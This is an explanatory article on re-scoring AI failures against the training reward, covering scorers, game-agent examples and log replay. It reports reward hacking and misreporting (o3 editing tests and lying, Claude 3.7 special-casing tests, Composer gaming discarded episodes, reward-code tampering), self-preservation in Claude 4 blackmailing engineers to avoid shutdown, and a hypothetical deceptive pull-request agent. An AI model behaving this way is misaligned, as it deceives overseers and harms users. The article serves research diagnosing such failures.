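# Re-scoring AI failures under the reward used in training

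## What it means to re-score a failure

To re-score a failure, an investigator takes the record of a trained AI system's misbehavior and scores it with the reward used to train the system. A high score means that training would have made the behavior more likely. The result helps developers decide whether to fix the reward itself or the range of situations in which the system trained.

### How training uses a reward

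In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the policy, attempts a task. A scorer gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The developers' wishes affect these updates only through the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the version for reasoning models as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model toward the correct ones, and repeating the process with the same questions.

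A trajectory, or episode, is the full record of one attempt. For a chatbot it may be just a prompt and a response. For a coding agent it includes the prompt, every output and tool call, whatever the tools returned, and the state of the files at the end. In Lambert's chapter *Definitions & Background*, a trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the goal of training is to maximize the expected sum of those rewards. An investigator who kept only the final answer from a long episode may therefore be unable to compute its score.

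### Three kinds of scorer

The training reward is whatever produced the scores used in training. For language models, it is usually a verifier, a reward model, an AI judge with a rubric, or a sum of these.

A verifier is a program that checks the result. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The script doesn't check the reasoning, so a muddled derivation that ends in 77 also gets 1. For code, the verifier typically runs unit tests. In Lambert's coding example, the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier tests it on three inputs. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit. A function that only stored the three expected answers would also get the full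 reward.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to score responses from examples of preference. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the network to give the preferred response the higher number. In the standard form that Lambert describes, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

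A 2-point gap between reward-model scores corresponds to a preference probability of about 88%, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 7 and 5. Only the difference is meaningful, so an investigator can learn very little from a single score such as 3.1.

An AI judge with a rubric sits somewhere between the two. The developers write a list of criteria for each prompt and give each criterion a weight, negative for things the response should avoid. A language model then decides, criterion by criterion, whether the response meets it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, set out a common formula: add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, then divide by the total of the positive weights. Take an invented rubric for a medical question, with +5 for telling the user to seek emergency care, +3 for asking about current medication and −4 for making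 up a dosage. A response that recommends emergency care and also makes up a dosage scores (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. Without the dosage it would have scored 0.625. (Plesner and colleagues call the judge itself a "verifier"; here that word is kept for programs.)

Developers mix these scorers and change the mix between models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes simple verifiers and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, its developers dropped the conventional reward model in favor of rubric-guided judging, with the policy network itself acting as the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a combined reward for a model that predicts what an agent's environment will return. A judge's rubric score runs from 5 to 25, a verifier gives 0 or 25 where one exists, and the two signals combine at 9 to 1. If that ratio is a weighted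 average, the sums come out like this:

- rubric score 20, verifier failed: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18
- rubric score 15, verifier passed: 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16

The prediction that failed the objective check gets the higher reward. An investigator who re-ran only the verifier would conclude that training had discouraged that prediction.

### Two failures from video games

Two game-playing agents, from 2016 and 2021, are still the standard examples of what a score can show. Both are tiny by today's standards, but their reward rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

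OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the player earns points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the track.

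OpenAI gives no point value for a target, so call it p, the same for every target, and suppose that a boat completing the course hits 30 of them:

- completing the course: 30 × p = 30p
- circling the lagoon n times: 3 × n × p = 3np

The circling boat catches up after ten circles and is ahead after the eleventh. The figure of 30 is invented, but any fixed number of targets gives the same result if the boat has time to keep circling. In the real game, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players, so its behavior was excellent under its training reward. DeepMind (2020) later explained that rewarding the boat for hitting targets along the way had made circling the optimal policy, or best available strategy.

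CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The coin paid 10, everything else paid 0, and reaching the coin ended the episode. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The arithmetic is brief:

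- training level, agent reaches the coin at the wall: 0 + 0 + … + 10 = 10
- test level, agent runs past the coin to the wall: 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0

Only episodes in which the agent missed the coin score zero. A follow-up on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent still picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggested that the small difference might come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. At 10 points per coin, the standard agent averages about 5.9 points per level. Someone who re-scored the whole test set and looked only at this average would think the agent was a mediocre player, even though the individual episodes show it playing competently while heading for the wrong place.

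The CoinRun agent also shows why the score has to come from the reward itself. Many training methods use a second network, the critic, that learns to predict future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. An investigator who used the critic's prediction in place of the reward would have given a high score to a run that earned nothing.

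### What a high or a low score suggests

Langosco and colleagues note that failures caused by a badly specified reward score highly on the training reward, while failures like the CoinRun agent's score poorly on it. A high score therefore suggests a fault in the reward, while a low score suggests a fault in what the policy learned. The boat's kind of failure is usually called specification gaming, and the coin agent's is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces the second kind to feedback that is correct but consistent with several goals. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent happened to learn "go right".

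The repairs that have worked fit this reading. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, even though the reward rule was unchanged. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also kept the goal unchanged and used an adversarial process to choose training levels on which the agent was falling furthest short. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) produced the CoinRun pattern in language models with training data that was entirely correct but confounded with position. Continued training without the bias reversed the shift, though unevenly. By contrast, more varied racecourses would have done little to change the boat's behavior as long as some of them had a lagoon.

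A low score doesn't show why an agent failed, so the trajectory has to be checked too. A CoinRun agent that falls into lava also earns 0, but because it lacks skill. Shah and colleagues describe a 3D game in which the scores separate the two kinds of failure more clearly. An agent had learned to follow an expert partner through a series of colored spheres. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, the kind of aimless failure that usually earns around 0. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skillfully and accumulated negative reward, doing far worse than an agent acting at random.

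This reading has limits because the two causes can combine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites models that occasionally tampered with their own reward code after training in environments that rewarded minor gaming such as flattery.

### Logged, recomputed and first-time scores

An investigator may be looking at any of three numbers, and they support different claims.

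The logged reward is the number the training system recorded when the episode took place. Training used this number, usually after rescaling it. The algorithm that Plesner and colleagues used, for instance, standardizes rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, so a response is reinforced only if it scores above the group's average. A bad episode with a high logged reward relative to its group is direct evidence that training reinforced the behavior.

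A recomputed reward comes from running the scorer again on an episode that training already scored. If the verifier is deterministic and the environment has not changed, the recomputed reward should match the logged one. A mismatch is worth investigating because someone may have edited the scorer since then, the replay may have missed part of the episode, or the policy may have interfered with the original scoring. Small differences mean less with an AI judge, whose scores can vary from one call to the next.

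A first-time score is the reward on an episode that training never scored, such as a conversation with a customer, a test, or an example that the investigator wrote. The CoinRun zero is a first-time score, because no training level had a coin away from the wall. No update used this score, so it describes the reward but had no part in shaping the policy. If a first-time score is high, training would have rewarded the behavior. To show that the reward taught the behavior, an investigator also needs training episodes in which something similar earned points.

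Scoring a failure for the first time is easy when the reward is a line of code, but the result is less clear when the reward came from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. They could not settle which kind of failure this was, because the people comparing answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and might well have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that they would have disagreed with each other.

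OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Investigators compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality stood out, scoring the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations. But goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward had never been applied. Scoring those conversations under the reward afterward could not have explained how the habit got there, even if the scores were high. OpenAI instead tracked the words over training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread from one setting to the other.

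### The steps in order

1. Collect the full trajectory and write down, in a sentence, which part of it is the failure.
2. Establish which reward trained the policy, including every component and its weight. Teams can disagree about this when a system went through several rounds of training.
3. Find the logged reward, if training scored the episode.
4. Obtain a clean scorer, meaning a copy of the training reward that the policy had no chance to alter.
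5. Replay the episode through the clean scorer, either from the stored text or by executing the actions again, and compare the result with the log. If the agent changed or deceived the original scorer, keep both numbers.
6. Score other responses to the same prompt, so that the failure's number has something to stand against.
7. If the available episodes mix the failure with other behavior, or are too few, build synthetic failure trajectories that isolate it, and score those.
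8. If a learned model produced any part of the score, check whether it is reliable on behavior of this kind, and set the score aside if it is not.
9. Report the score with its comparison, say whether it is logged, recomputed or first-time, and only then say whether it points to the reward or to what the policy learned.

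## Choosing the reward to score the failure against

An investigator who finds a failure in the training logs usually doesn't have to choose a reward, because the log records the task, the scorer and the score. When a customer reports a failure, the report normally includes none of this, so the investigator has to decide what reward the episode would have received in training. There may be several defensible answers.

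Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem after users complained that OpenAI's o3 model lied and cheated. Many people called this "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming like the CoastRunners boat's. Byrnes objected that the examples came from deployment, where there was no reward to hack. A customer who sees o3 edit the unit tests instead of fixing the code doesn't know whether any scorer rewarded that in training. Byrnes described two training histories that would explain the behavior equally well. Training may have rewarded o3 for answers it reached by cheating, or the training tasks may have been cheat-proof but made the model ruthless about getting results, which later led it to cheat. Customers can't tell which happened because they don't have the training records. Anthropic, which can see its own training runs, attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of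 special-casing tests to reward hacking during training.

Some deployed systems do receive rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into reward signals and ships an updated model as often as every five hours. A failure that a Composer user reports may therefore have a logged reward. But the log can be misleading if the training pipeline discards some episodes. Cursor originally discarded episodes with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Someone searching the log for invalid calls with high rewards would have found nothing. The investigator needs to know which episodes the pipeline discarded, as well as how it scored the rest.

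### Candidates for a failure without a reward

The usual starting point is the nearest training environment, where an environment is a type of task together with its scorer. If a deployed coding agent deletes a failing test, the nearest environment is probably software repair with unit tests. This choice has the closest link to the policy's history because that scorer shaped how the policy writes code. According to Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment*, applying the original reward in a new setting makes sense if the two settings are fairly similar, such as playing Go against an AI and against a human, or if the reward is fairly general. After a large shift, such as from a simulation to the real world, people could reasonably extend the reward in several ways.

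The environment that looks nearest may also be the wrong one, so it is safer to compare several rewards, as OpenAI's audit did, than to pick one by resemblance. For a goblin in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the obvious choice would have been the reward for ordinary conversation, but the reward for the Nerdy personality seems to have started the habit. OpenAI had a clue to this because the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

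A general reward model is the natural choice for open-ended conversation, where no program can check the answer. But it will return a number for nearly any text, even when the number is meaningless, so the investigator needs the version that trained this policy and has to call it the same way training did. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) shows how much the calling method can change between models. For an earlier model, NVIDIA compared the policy's responses with one another. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's chat specialist, it compared every response with a fixed response from another developer's model, Gemma 4 31B, and used the mean of several rubric scores. The same bad answer could score well under one method and poorly under the other.

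The investigator could instead go back to the people whose preferences trained the reward model. People can judge situations that no scorer anticipated, but their answers are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent enough that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases in which one annotator had scored two similar prompt-response pairs at least 15 points apart. Such inconsistencies were routine for the typical annotator and not limited to a few careless ones.

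One labeler's verdict on one failure is weak evidence. It is better to ask several labelers, repeat some of the questions, and report how the verdicts split. The labelers should also have their original instructions, since InstructGPT's labelers, for example, were told to put helpfulness first. If the policy was trained on the scores of a reward model that had learned from the labelers, those scores were the training reward. If the labelers reject a response that the reward model scores highly, training would have encouraged that response, and the fault lies in how the reward model learned from its labels.

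Sometimes the right answer is that no training reward applies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations:

- the training meant to make Claude well behaved was accidentally encouraging the behavior
- the behavior was a bad generalization from some other part of training
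- safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about AI

Kutasov and colleagues now think a gap in training was largely responsible for the blackmail. In the blackmail tests, the model used tools on its own, while nearly all of the harmlessness training at the time consisted of chats without tools. An investigator could still have scored the blackmail transcript with the preference model from that period, which the researchers say was poorly calibrated in this setting, but the score would have obscured the more useful finding that training had hardly covered the situation. The fix supports this explanation. Adding tool definitions to the harmlessness tasks and varying their system prompts substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer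 them.

A finding that no reward applies is worth reporting only after a search for one. In the report, the investigator should list the environments they considered and explain why each was too different from the failure.

### Several scorers for one transcript

A model trained on many tasks has many rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 21 environments at once, including math, code, safety, chat and puzzles. Even the same math question could be scored under different rewards, because NVIDIA put a small share of prompts, at first 2%, into a "low-effort" mode in which the reward depended on the response's length as well as its correctness. To score a long, correct answer, an investigator would have to know which mode the prompt was in.

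Its successor's training routed each sample to the scorer for its environment. Some of the scorers that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes, including those for specialist models trained along the way, have little in common:

| Task | Scorer |
|---|---|
| Competitive programming | A program compiles and tests the code: 1 for full credit, otherwise 0 |
| Math and science questions | Another language model judges whether the answer is correct |
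| Tracking objects in video | A program gives a sliding score for location, visibility and completeness |
| Chat | A reward model compares the response with a fixed one |

Suppose a customer asks an agent to repair a program and explain the repair. The agent hard-codes the outputs that the tests expect, then writes a warm, confident explanation. The transcript is part coding and part chat, so it should go through both scorers. If the tests return 1 and the chat reward model ranks the explanation below an honest one, the investigator should report both results separately. An average would describe neither reward, and it would not have affected the policy unless training added the two together.

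Separate reporting is also worthwhile when training did combine the scores. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, examined the common practice of adding up several rewards, subtracting the average total for the group of responses to the same prompt, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Take two responses and two pass-or-fail checks:

- totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71
- totals of 0 and 2 also become −0.71 and +0.71

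A response that passes one check gets the same push as a response that passes both. An investigator can't tell from the total of 1 or the push of 0.71 which scorer approved. Some developers also make one reward conditional on another, for example by giving points for good formatting only if the answer is correct. The investigator then needs the combining rule too, because a formatting score of 1 on a wrong answer would not have counted.

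Occasionally, the scorers don't produce all of the training signal. For its video specialist, NVIDIA gave a response with malformed reasoning tags a task reward of 0, then replaced its training signal with −5. A wrong multiple-choice answer also has a task reward of 0, so re-scoring alone would make the two failures look equally discouraged.

The last stage that changed Nemotron 3.5 Super's main network used no task reward at all. NVIDIA had trained specialist models, or teachers, for areas such as coding agents, reasoning and chat. The final model, called the student, then wrote its own responses, and the teacher for that area supplied a probability for every token, meaning each word or piece of a word. The signal for a token was

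log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the signal was about +0.69 and the token became more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.05, the signal was about −1.79. A second round softened the negative signals. An investigator can score the failure with the reward that trained the relevant teacher, but that reward affected the student only through the teacher. A more direct check is whether the teacher gave the failure's tokens a higher probability than the student did. Before this stage, the student also went through 120 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the rewards from those steps apply to it directly. Lightning, the smaller model in the same report, skipped the teacher stage, so it avoids this complication.

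### When the same reward has two definitions

Finding the right environment may not settle which reward to use, because people can describe the same reward in ways that give identical scores throughout training but different scores afterward. Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, made up an example. Developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Human programmers check whether each one is useful, and if it is, they merge it and the system receives a reward. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds "human farms" where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

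Whether this failure scores well depends on what the reward was. It could be a programmer's judgment of how well the pull request implements the feature, or the probability that the programmer merges it.

| Pull request | Usefulness, as judged | Probability of a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Useful feature, in training | High | High |
| Print statements, in the human farm | Low | High |

Every training episode looks like the top row, so we cannot tell from the training data which definition is correct. The farm scores badly under the usefulness definition, which places the fault in what the policy learned, but it scores well under the merge definition, which places the fault in the reward.

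Shah tried the example on more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called it outer misalignment, meaning a fault in the reward. He also gave them a second version, in which the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment, meaning a fault in what the policy learned. But the second version only adds information to the first, so the two answers can't both be right.

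The example is extreme, but the ambiguity can arise in ordinary work. Suppose a deployed agent writes in its pull request that all the tests pass, when they don't, and a hurried reviewer merges it. The investigator should check what the training code used as the reward. If it used a merge flag, the merge definition is the literal one. If it used reviewers' quality ratings, the usefulness definition is closer. Even with a merge flag, the score may depend on the reviewer, because reviewers in training may have had time to run the tests. The investigator should state in the report which kind of reviewer the score assumes, and give both scores if they differ.

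Shah regards CoinRun as clearer because its reward is a program. Nobody has to guess what a person would have decided about a coin in a new place, and people readily agree on how the rule applies there. This makes the score easy to determine, but the program may still reward the wrong thing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes the reward is reliable in the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes, but concedes that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

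### Whether a reward that was never given can explain a failure

A commenter thought Shah's argument missed the main difficulty. The commenter wrote that investigators often know what the reward would have been, because they can query the reward function, the reward model or the labelers. But a reward for a situation that never came up in training had no influence on the finished policy, so the commenter thought it made no sense to classify the policy's failure by that reward, even if investigators know it. Shah agreed and called this another good reason to be skeptical of classifying failures this way.

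The objection is right about causes. Ngo had made a similar point in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, tracing failures to both the rewards the policy received in training and how it generalized from them. Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few training examples would have been enough, the rewards were mainly to blame, but if the failure would have survived extensive corrections, the main cause was the policy's own tendencies. Ngo treats this division as rough because both contribute to everything a policy does.

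Re-scoring still shows which behavior earns a high reward. Suppose the software-repair verifier runs only the tests that remain, so it gives a 1 to the episode in which the deployed agent deleted a failing test. Developers who plan to use this verifier again now know that it can reward this behavior, whatever caused the present failure. In the next training run, a policy may delete a failing test and actually receive that reward.

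To say anything about the cause, the investigator has to search the training episodes for deleted tests. If there are many, and they earned higher rewards than other attempts at the same tasks, the verifier's rewards probably contributed to the habit. If there are none, the investigator should look for related behavior, such as hard-coding expected outputs, since a policy rewarded for one habit can later show it in a different form. If that search also finds nothing, the score of 1 shows only how the verifier grades deleted tests, not why the failure happened. Fixing the verifier and repeating the same training probably wouldn't help in that case because, as Shah points out, correcting feedback on inputs that training never produced doesn't change the resulting system.

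## Replaying a logged episode through the reward

After choosing a reward, the investigator collects the trajectory, loads the version of the scorer used in training, confirms that it reproduces the logged rewards of ordinary episodes, scores the failure, and splits the total into its components. Most mistakes happen before the failure is scored. A replay with a missing tool output or the wrong parser still produces a score, often a low one. Because a low score suggests a fault in what the policy learned, a broken replay can lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

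### Scoring stored text or executing the actions again

The investigator can score the text in the log, or rerun the recorded actions in a restored environment and score the outcome. The choice depends on what the scorer takes as input.

A reward model or an AI judge takes text as input, so re-scoring an episode with one requires only the stored prompt and response, in the format used in training. Some reward programs also take only text. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) explains that in verl, a framework for reinforcement learning on language models, the reward function often receives just the model's output and the correct answer. If the reward also depends on tool calls or search results, the function has to extract them from the output. An investigator can recompute such a reward from the log alone.

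A verifier that runs unit tests needs the project files as the agent left them. If the log includes the agent's final patch (its complete set of code changes), the investigator can apply it to a clean copy of the project and run the tests. Without a patch or a saved final state, the investigator has to restore the starting environment and run every recorded command in order, which takes longer and fails more often.

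In both cases the policy generates nothing new. Rerunning it on the task would produce another episode, which might not contain the failure. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a canned list of tool responses is not enough when an agent runs again, because the agent may send different queries. Here the recorded actions are fixed, so this problem arises only if the scorer itself makes tool calls, for example to look up a citation.

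### What the log has to contain

Verma recommends writing one record per training episode, with these fields:

| Field | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Run, step, sample and dataset identifiers | Link the episode to model checkpoints and evaluations |
| Hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt | Finds duplicates without storing the full prompt each time |
| Completion text | Allows fresh parsing when the reward code changes |
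| Tool calls | Reveal spam, invalid calls and answers given without searching |
| Digest of tool responses | Shows whether the answer rests on what the tools returned, without huge logs |
| Total reward | The single number that training used |
| Reward components | Show which term the policy exploited |
| Correctness, exact match and word overlap | Record how well the answer matched the truth |
| Grounding, number of queries, redundancy | Describe behavior that the total hides |
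| Format-error, parse-error and truncation flags | Catch failures that produce no error message |
| Reward version and parser version | Make old scores reproducible after the code changes |

Verma designed this list for auditing training runs, and a replay needs somewhat more information. Nobody can turn a hash back into a prompt, so the log has to store each prompt in full at least once. A digest of the tool responses may also be too short for a scorer that checks whether the answer agrees with its sources. With only the digest, the scorer could give an agent zero for grounding even though the agent had read the right page.

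Verma also accepts logging only a sample of training episodes when the volume is too high. That makes a search of the log less likely to find earlier examples of the failure. If the log keeps 5% of episodes and the behavior occurred in ten training episodes, the chance that the log contains none of the ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Truncated text can also make a replayed score unreliable. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) stored at most 4,000 characters of each output in their tests of tool use, and 18 of the 100 first outputs from their largest model reached the limit. In a labeling exercise, they cut outputs at 2,400 characters. One tool call began at character 2,585, so the annotator could not have labeled it correctly. The investigator should check whether the response was cut off during training or only in the log. If it was cut off during training, the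 scorer received the same shortened text, and the replay should use it. If it was cut off only in the log, the missing text may have earned or lost reward, so a score for the remainder is unreliable.

To rerun the actions, the investigator also needs the starting files, the software versions, each command with its time limit, and the state of anything random. The general rule in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is to record every input that could differ on a second run.

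### Loading the scorer and checking it on ordinary episodes

A matching scorer includes the reward code, the parser, the component weights and, for a learned model, its exact version and settings. For an AI judge, the wording of its instructions also matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), rephrasing a judge's instructions without altering their meaning changed its usual preference in 5 of 20 cases.

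Judges that developers rent from another company can change or disappear. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points. The provider withdrew access to a third version, Sonnet 4, partway through the study. If the judge used in training is gone, the logged rewards are the only record of how it scored. An investigator who uses its successor should report the result as a different judge's score.

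The reproduction check catches most of these problems. The investigator takes ordinary episodes from the same environment and roughly the same stage of training, re-scores them, and compares the scores with those in the log. If a deterministic verifier matches the log on all of 60 episodes, the true mismatch rate is probably below 3/60, or 5%, by the rule of three (an approximate 95% upper bound when no mismatches are observed).

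The sample has to include high rewards as well as low ones. A broken scorer that always returns 0 will agree with any number of zeros in the log. The episodes should also resemble the failure in length and tool use. When the scores don't match, the pattern often suggests the cause:

| Mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All scores differ by the same amount or factor | The log recorded the reward after rescaling |
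| Only long episodes differ | Truncation |
| Only episodes with tool calls differ | The parser, or missing tool outputs |
| Episodes differ after a certain training step | Someone changed the reward during the run |
| Scores scatter around the logged values | Randomness in a judge, or rounding |

Twenty episodes may be enough to detect a change in an AI judge's version. Sunkavalli found that grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

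If a reward model produced the logged score, comparing the replayed score with it requires a tolerance for rounding. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) compared scoring responses one at a time with scoring them in batches of eight. The scores were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU.

Lower-precision arithmetic can produce much larger differences. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), a language model scored answer options in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. At the size of those scores, the smallest step was 0.125. Changing the batch size from one to eight moved the scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, although repeating a run with the same batch size gave identical results. A reward model in the same format has the same coarse steps, although these scores did not come from one. Under the preference formula given earlier, a shift of 1.75 would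 turn an even split into an 85% preference.

Two number formats with the same number of bits can give different results. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), switching to bfloat16 changed 2 of 192 labels from a GPT-2 classifier, while another 16-bit format changed none. It is safest to use the same number format and batch size as in training, then set the tolerance from the differences seen when replaying ordinary episodes.

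### How execution replay breaks

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) needed exact replays to restart coding agents from the middle of failed runs. For each episode, they started a fresh container, a sealed copy of the original software environment, and ran the recorded commands with their original time limits. After every command, they compared the output, return code and changed files with the record. They masked details such as timestamps, temporary paths and memory addresses, which change harmlessly between runs. They dropped the episode at the first remaining difference.

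By this standard, 70 of 94 episodes (74%) replayed. The other 24 printed truly random values. An investigator using the same rule may lose a quarter of the failures and should report how many, since the lost episodes may differ from the rest.

A strict rule can also reject replays that would have given the right score. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed episodes from AppWorld, a simulated world of phone, email and music apps. With the declared random seed, 42 replays matched the record in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the additional rejections under the declared seed came from messages about when a login token would expire.

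The test results matched in all 70 episodes that Liu and Lu could measure, under both settings, so the rejected replays would have given the correct score for a reward based only on those tests. But every episode was a failure, so this shows only that replaying did not turn a failure into a pass. In four cases, the phone database differed after the replay and the tests did not detect it. A reward that checked those records could have given a different score.

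A random seed fixes only where a sequence of random numbers starts, so a snapshot from the middle of an episode also needs the current position in the sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 snapshots whose recorded contents were identical to the originals and continued each with a fixed script. The continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Restoring the position in the random sequence removed every difference.

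Five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, even while they disagreed with the original run. Agreement between replays is therefore little evidence that they match the original, so replays have to be compared with the logged episode. These differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, but they could have under a reward that deducted points for tool errors.

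If a judge or reward model supplies part of the reward, it should score the stored transcript, even when the tests need a replay. Otherwise it may read tool errors or expiry times that were not in the original episode.

Software updates cause similar trouble. If a library has removed a function since the episode took place, code that used it and passed its tests during training now fails them, and the verifier returns 0. Using the original container image fixes this, if someone kept it. Even small changes can show up in a replay. Two of Liu and Lu's replays differed from the record only in how Python displayed an error.

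Live websites are harder to replay because an investigator usually cannot restore a site to its earlier state and should not repeat an action such as a purchase. Shen and colleagues ran their replays without network access, as did Liu and Lu. For an agent that used the web, the practical choice is to score the stored pages. If the reward depended on something that nobody stored, such as whether a booking went through, the investigator has only the logged reward.

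When a replay breaks, the investigator should record "could not score" rather than zero. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an office-work model, describes a system that rejects a replay if the restored state or the grader's requirements don't match. The system also counts environment and grader failures separately from model failures. Time limits need the same care because a slow machine can make correct code look like a failure. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets a scorer distinguish a program that ran too long from a sandbox that stopped responding. UK AISI explains that this keeps sandbox failures from counting as wrong answers.

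### When the parser discards a tool call

A language model writes a tool call as text, and a parser turns that text into an action. If the text is not in the format the parser expects, the system may return an empty list of calls without reporting an error. In the log, this looks the same as the model deciding not to use the tool.

Wang and Sang measured the effect with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on a standard tool-calling benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The documentation for the serving software listed a parser called Hermes for the Qwen2.5 family, but this model's calls lacked the markers that Hermes looks for. Wang and Sang kept the weights and test cases fixed and varied two parts: the template that presents the tools to the model, and the parser that reads its output. These are the numbers of successfully parsed responses out of 200:

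| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

Replacing both parts raised the official score from 0.00 to 0.96 on simple Python calls and from 0.00 to 0.19 on tasks with several turns.

The new template also changed what the model wrote, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how calls were extracted from the text. Wang and Sang isolated that effect by running a different extraction program on 100 stored responses from the setup that scored 0.00, without having the model generate new text. The program recovered 97 properly structured calls, of which 92 passed the benchmark's checker.

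They then trained the 7B model twice for 150 steps, changing only the parser inside verl. With the mismatched parser, the model produced 8,689 outputs that looked like tool calls, but the system executed only 10 calls. It executed 16,844 with the matching parser. An investigator reading only the structured log from the mismatched run would have concluded that the model almost never tried to test its code.

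The mismatched parser badly distorted the record of the model's behavior, but in this experiment repairing it made no detectable difference to how well the finished model coded. On 542 held-out problems, the model trained with the mismatched parser solved 430, and the model trained with the repaired parser solved 427. Each parser was used in one short training run, so a longer run might show an effect.

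To check for this problem, the investigator runs the raw output through the training parser and compares the extracted calls with the calls in the text. If a call is missing, two scores are worth reporting. The score with the training parser is the reward that training would have given. The score with a parser that can extract the call shows how the reward treats the behavior. If the first score is 0 and the second is 1, the first was low because the training parser missed the call.

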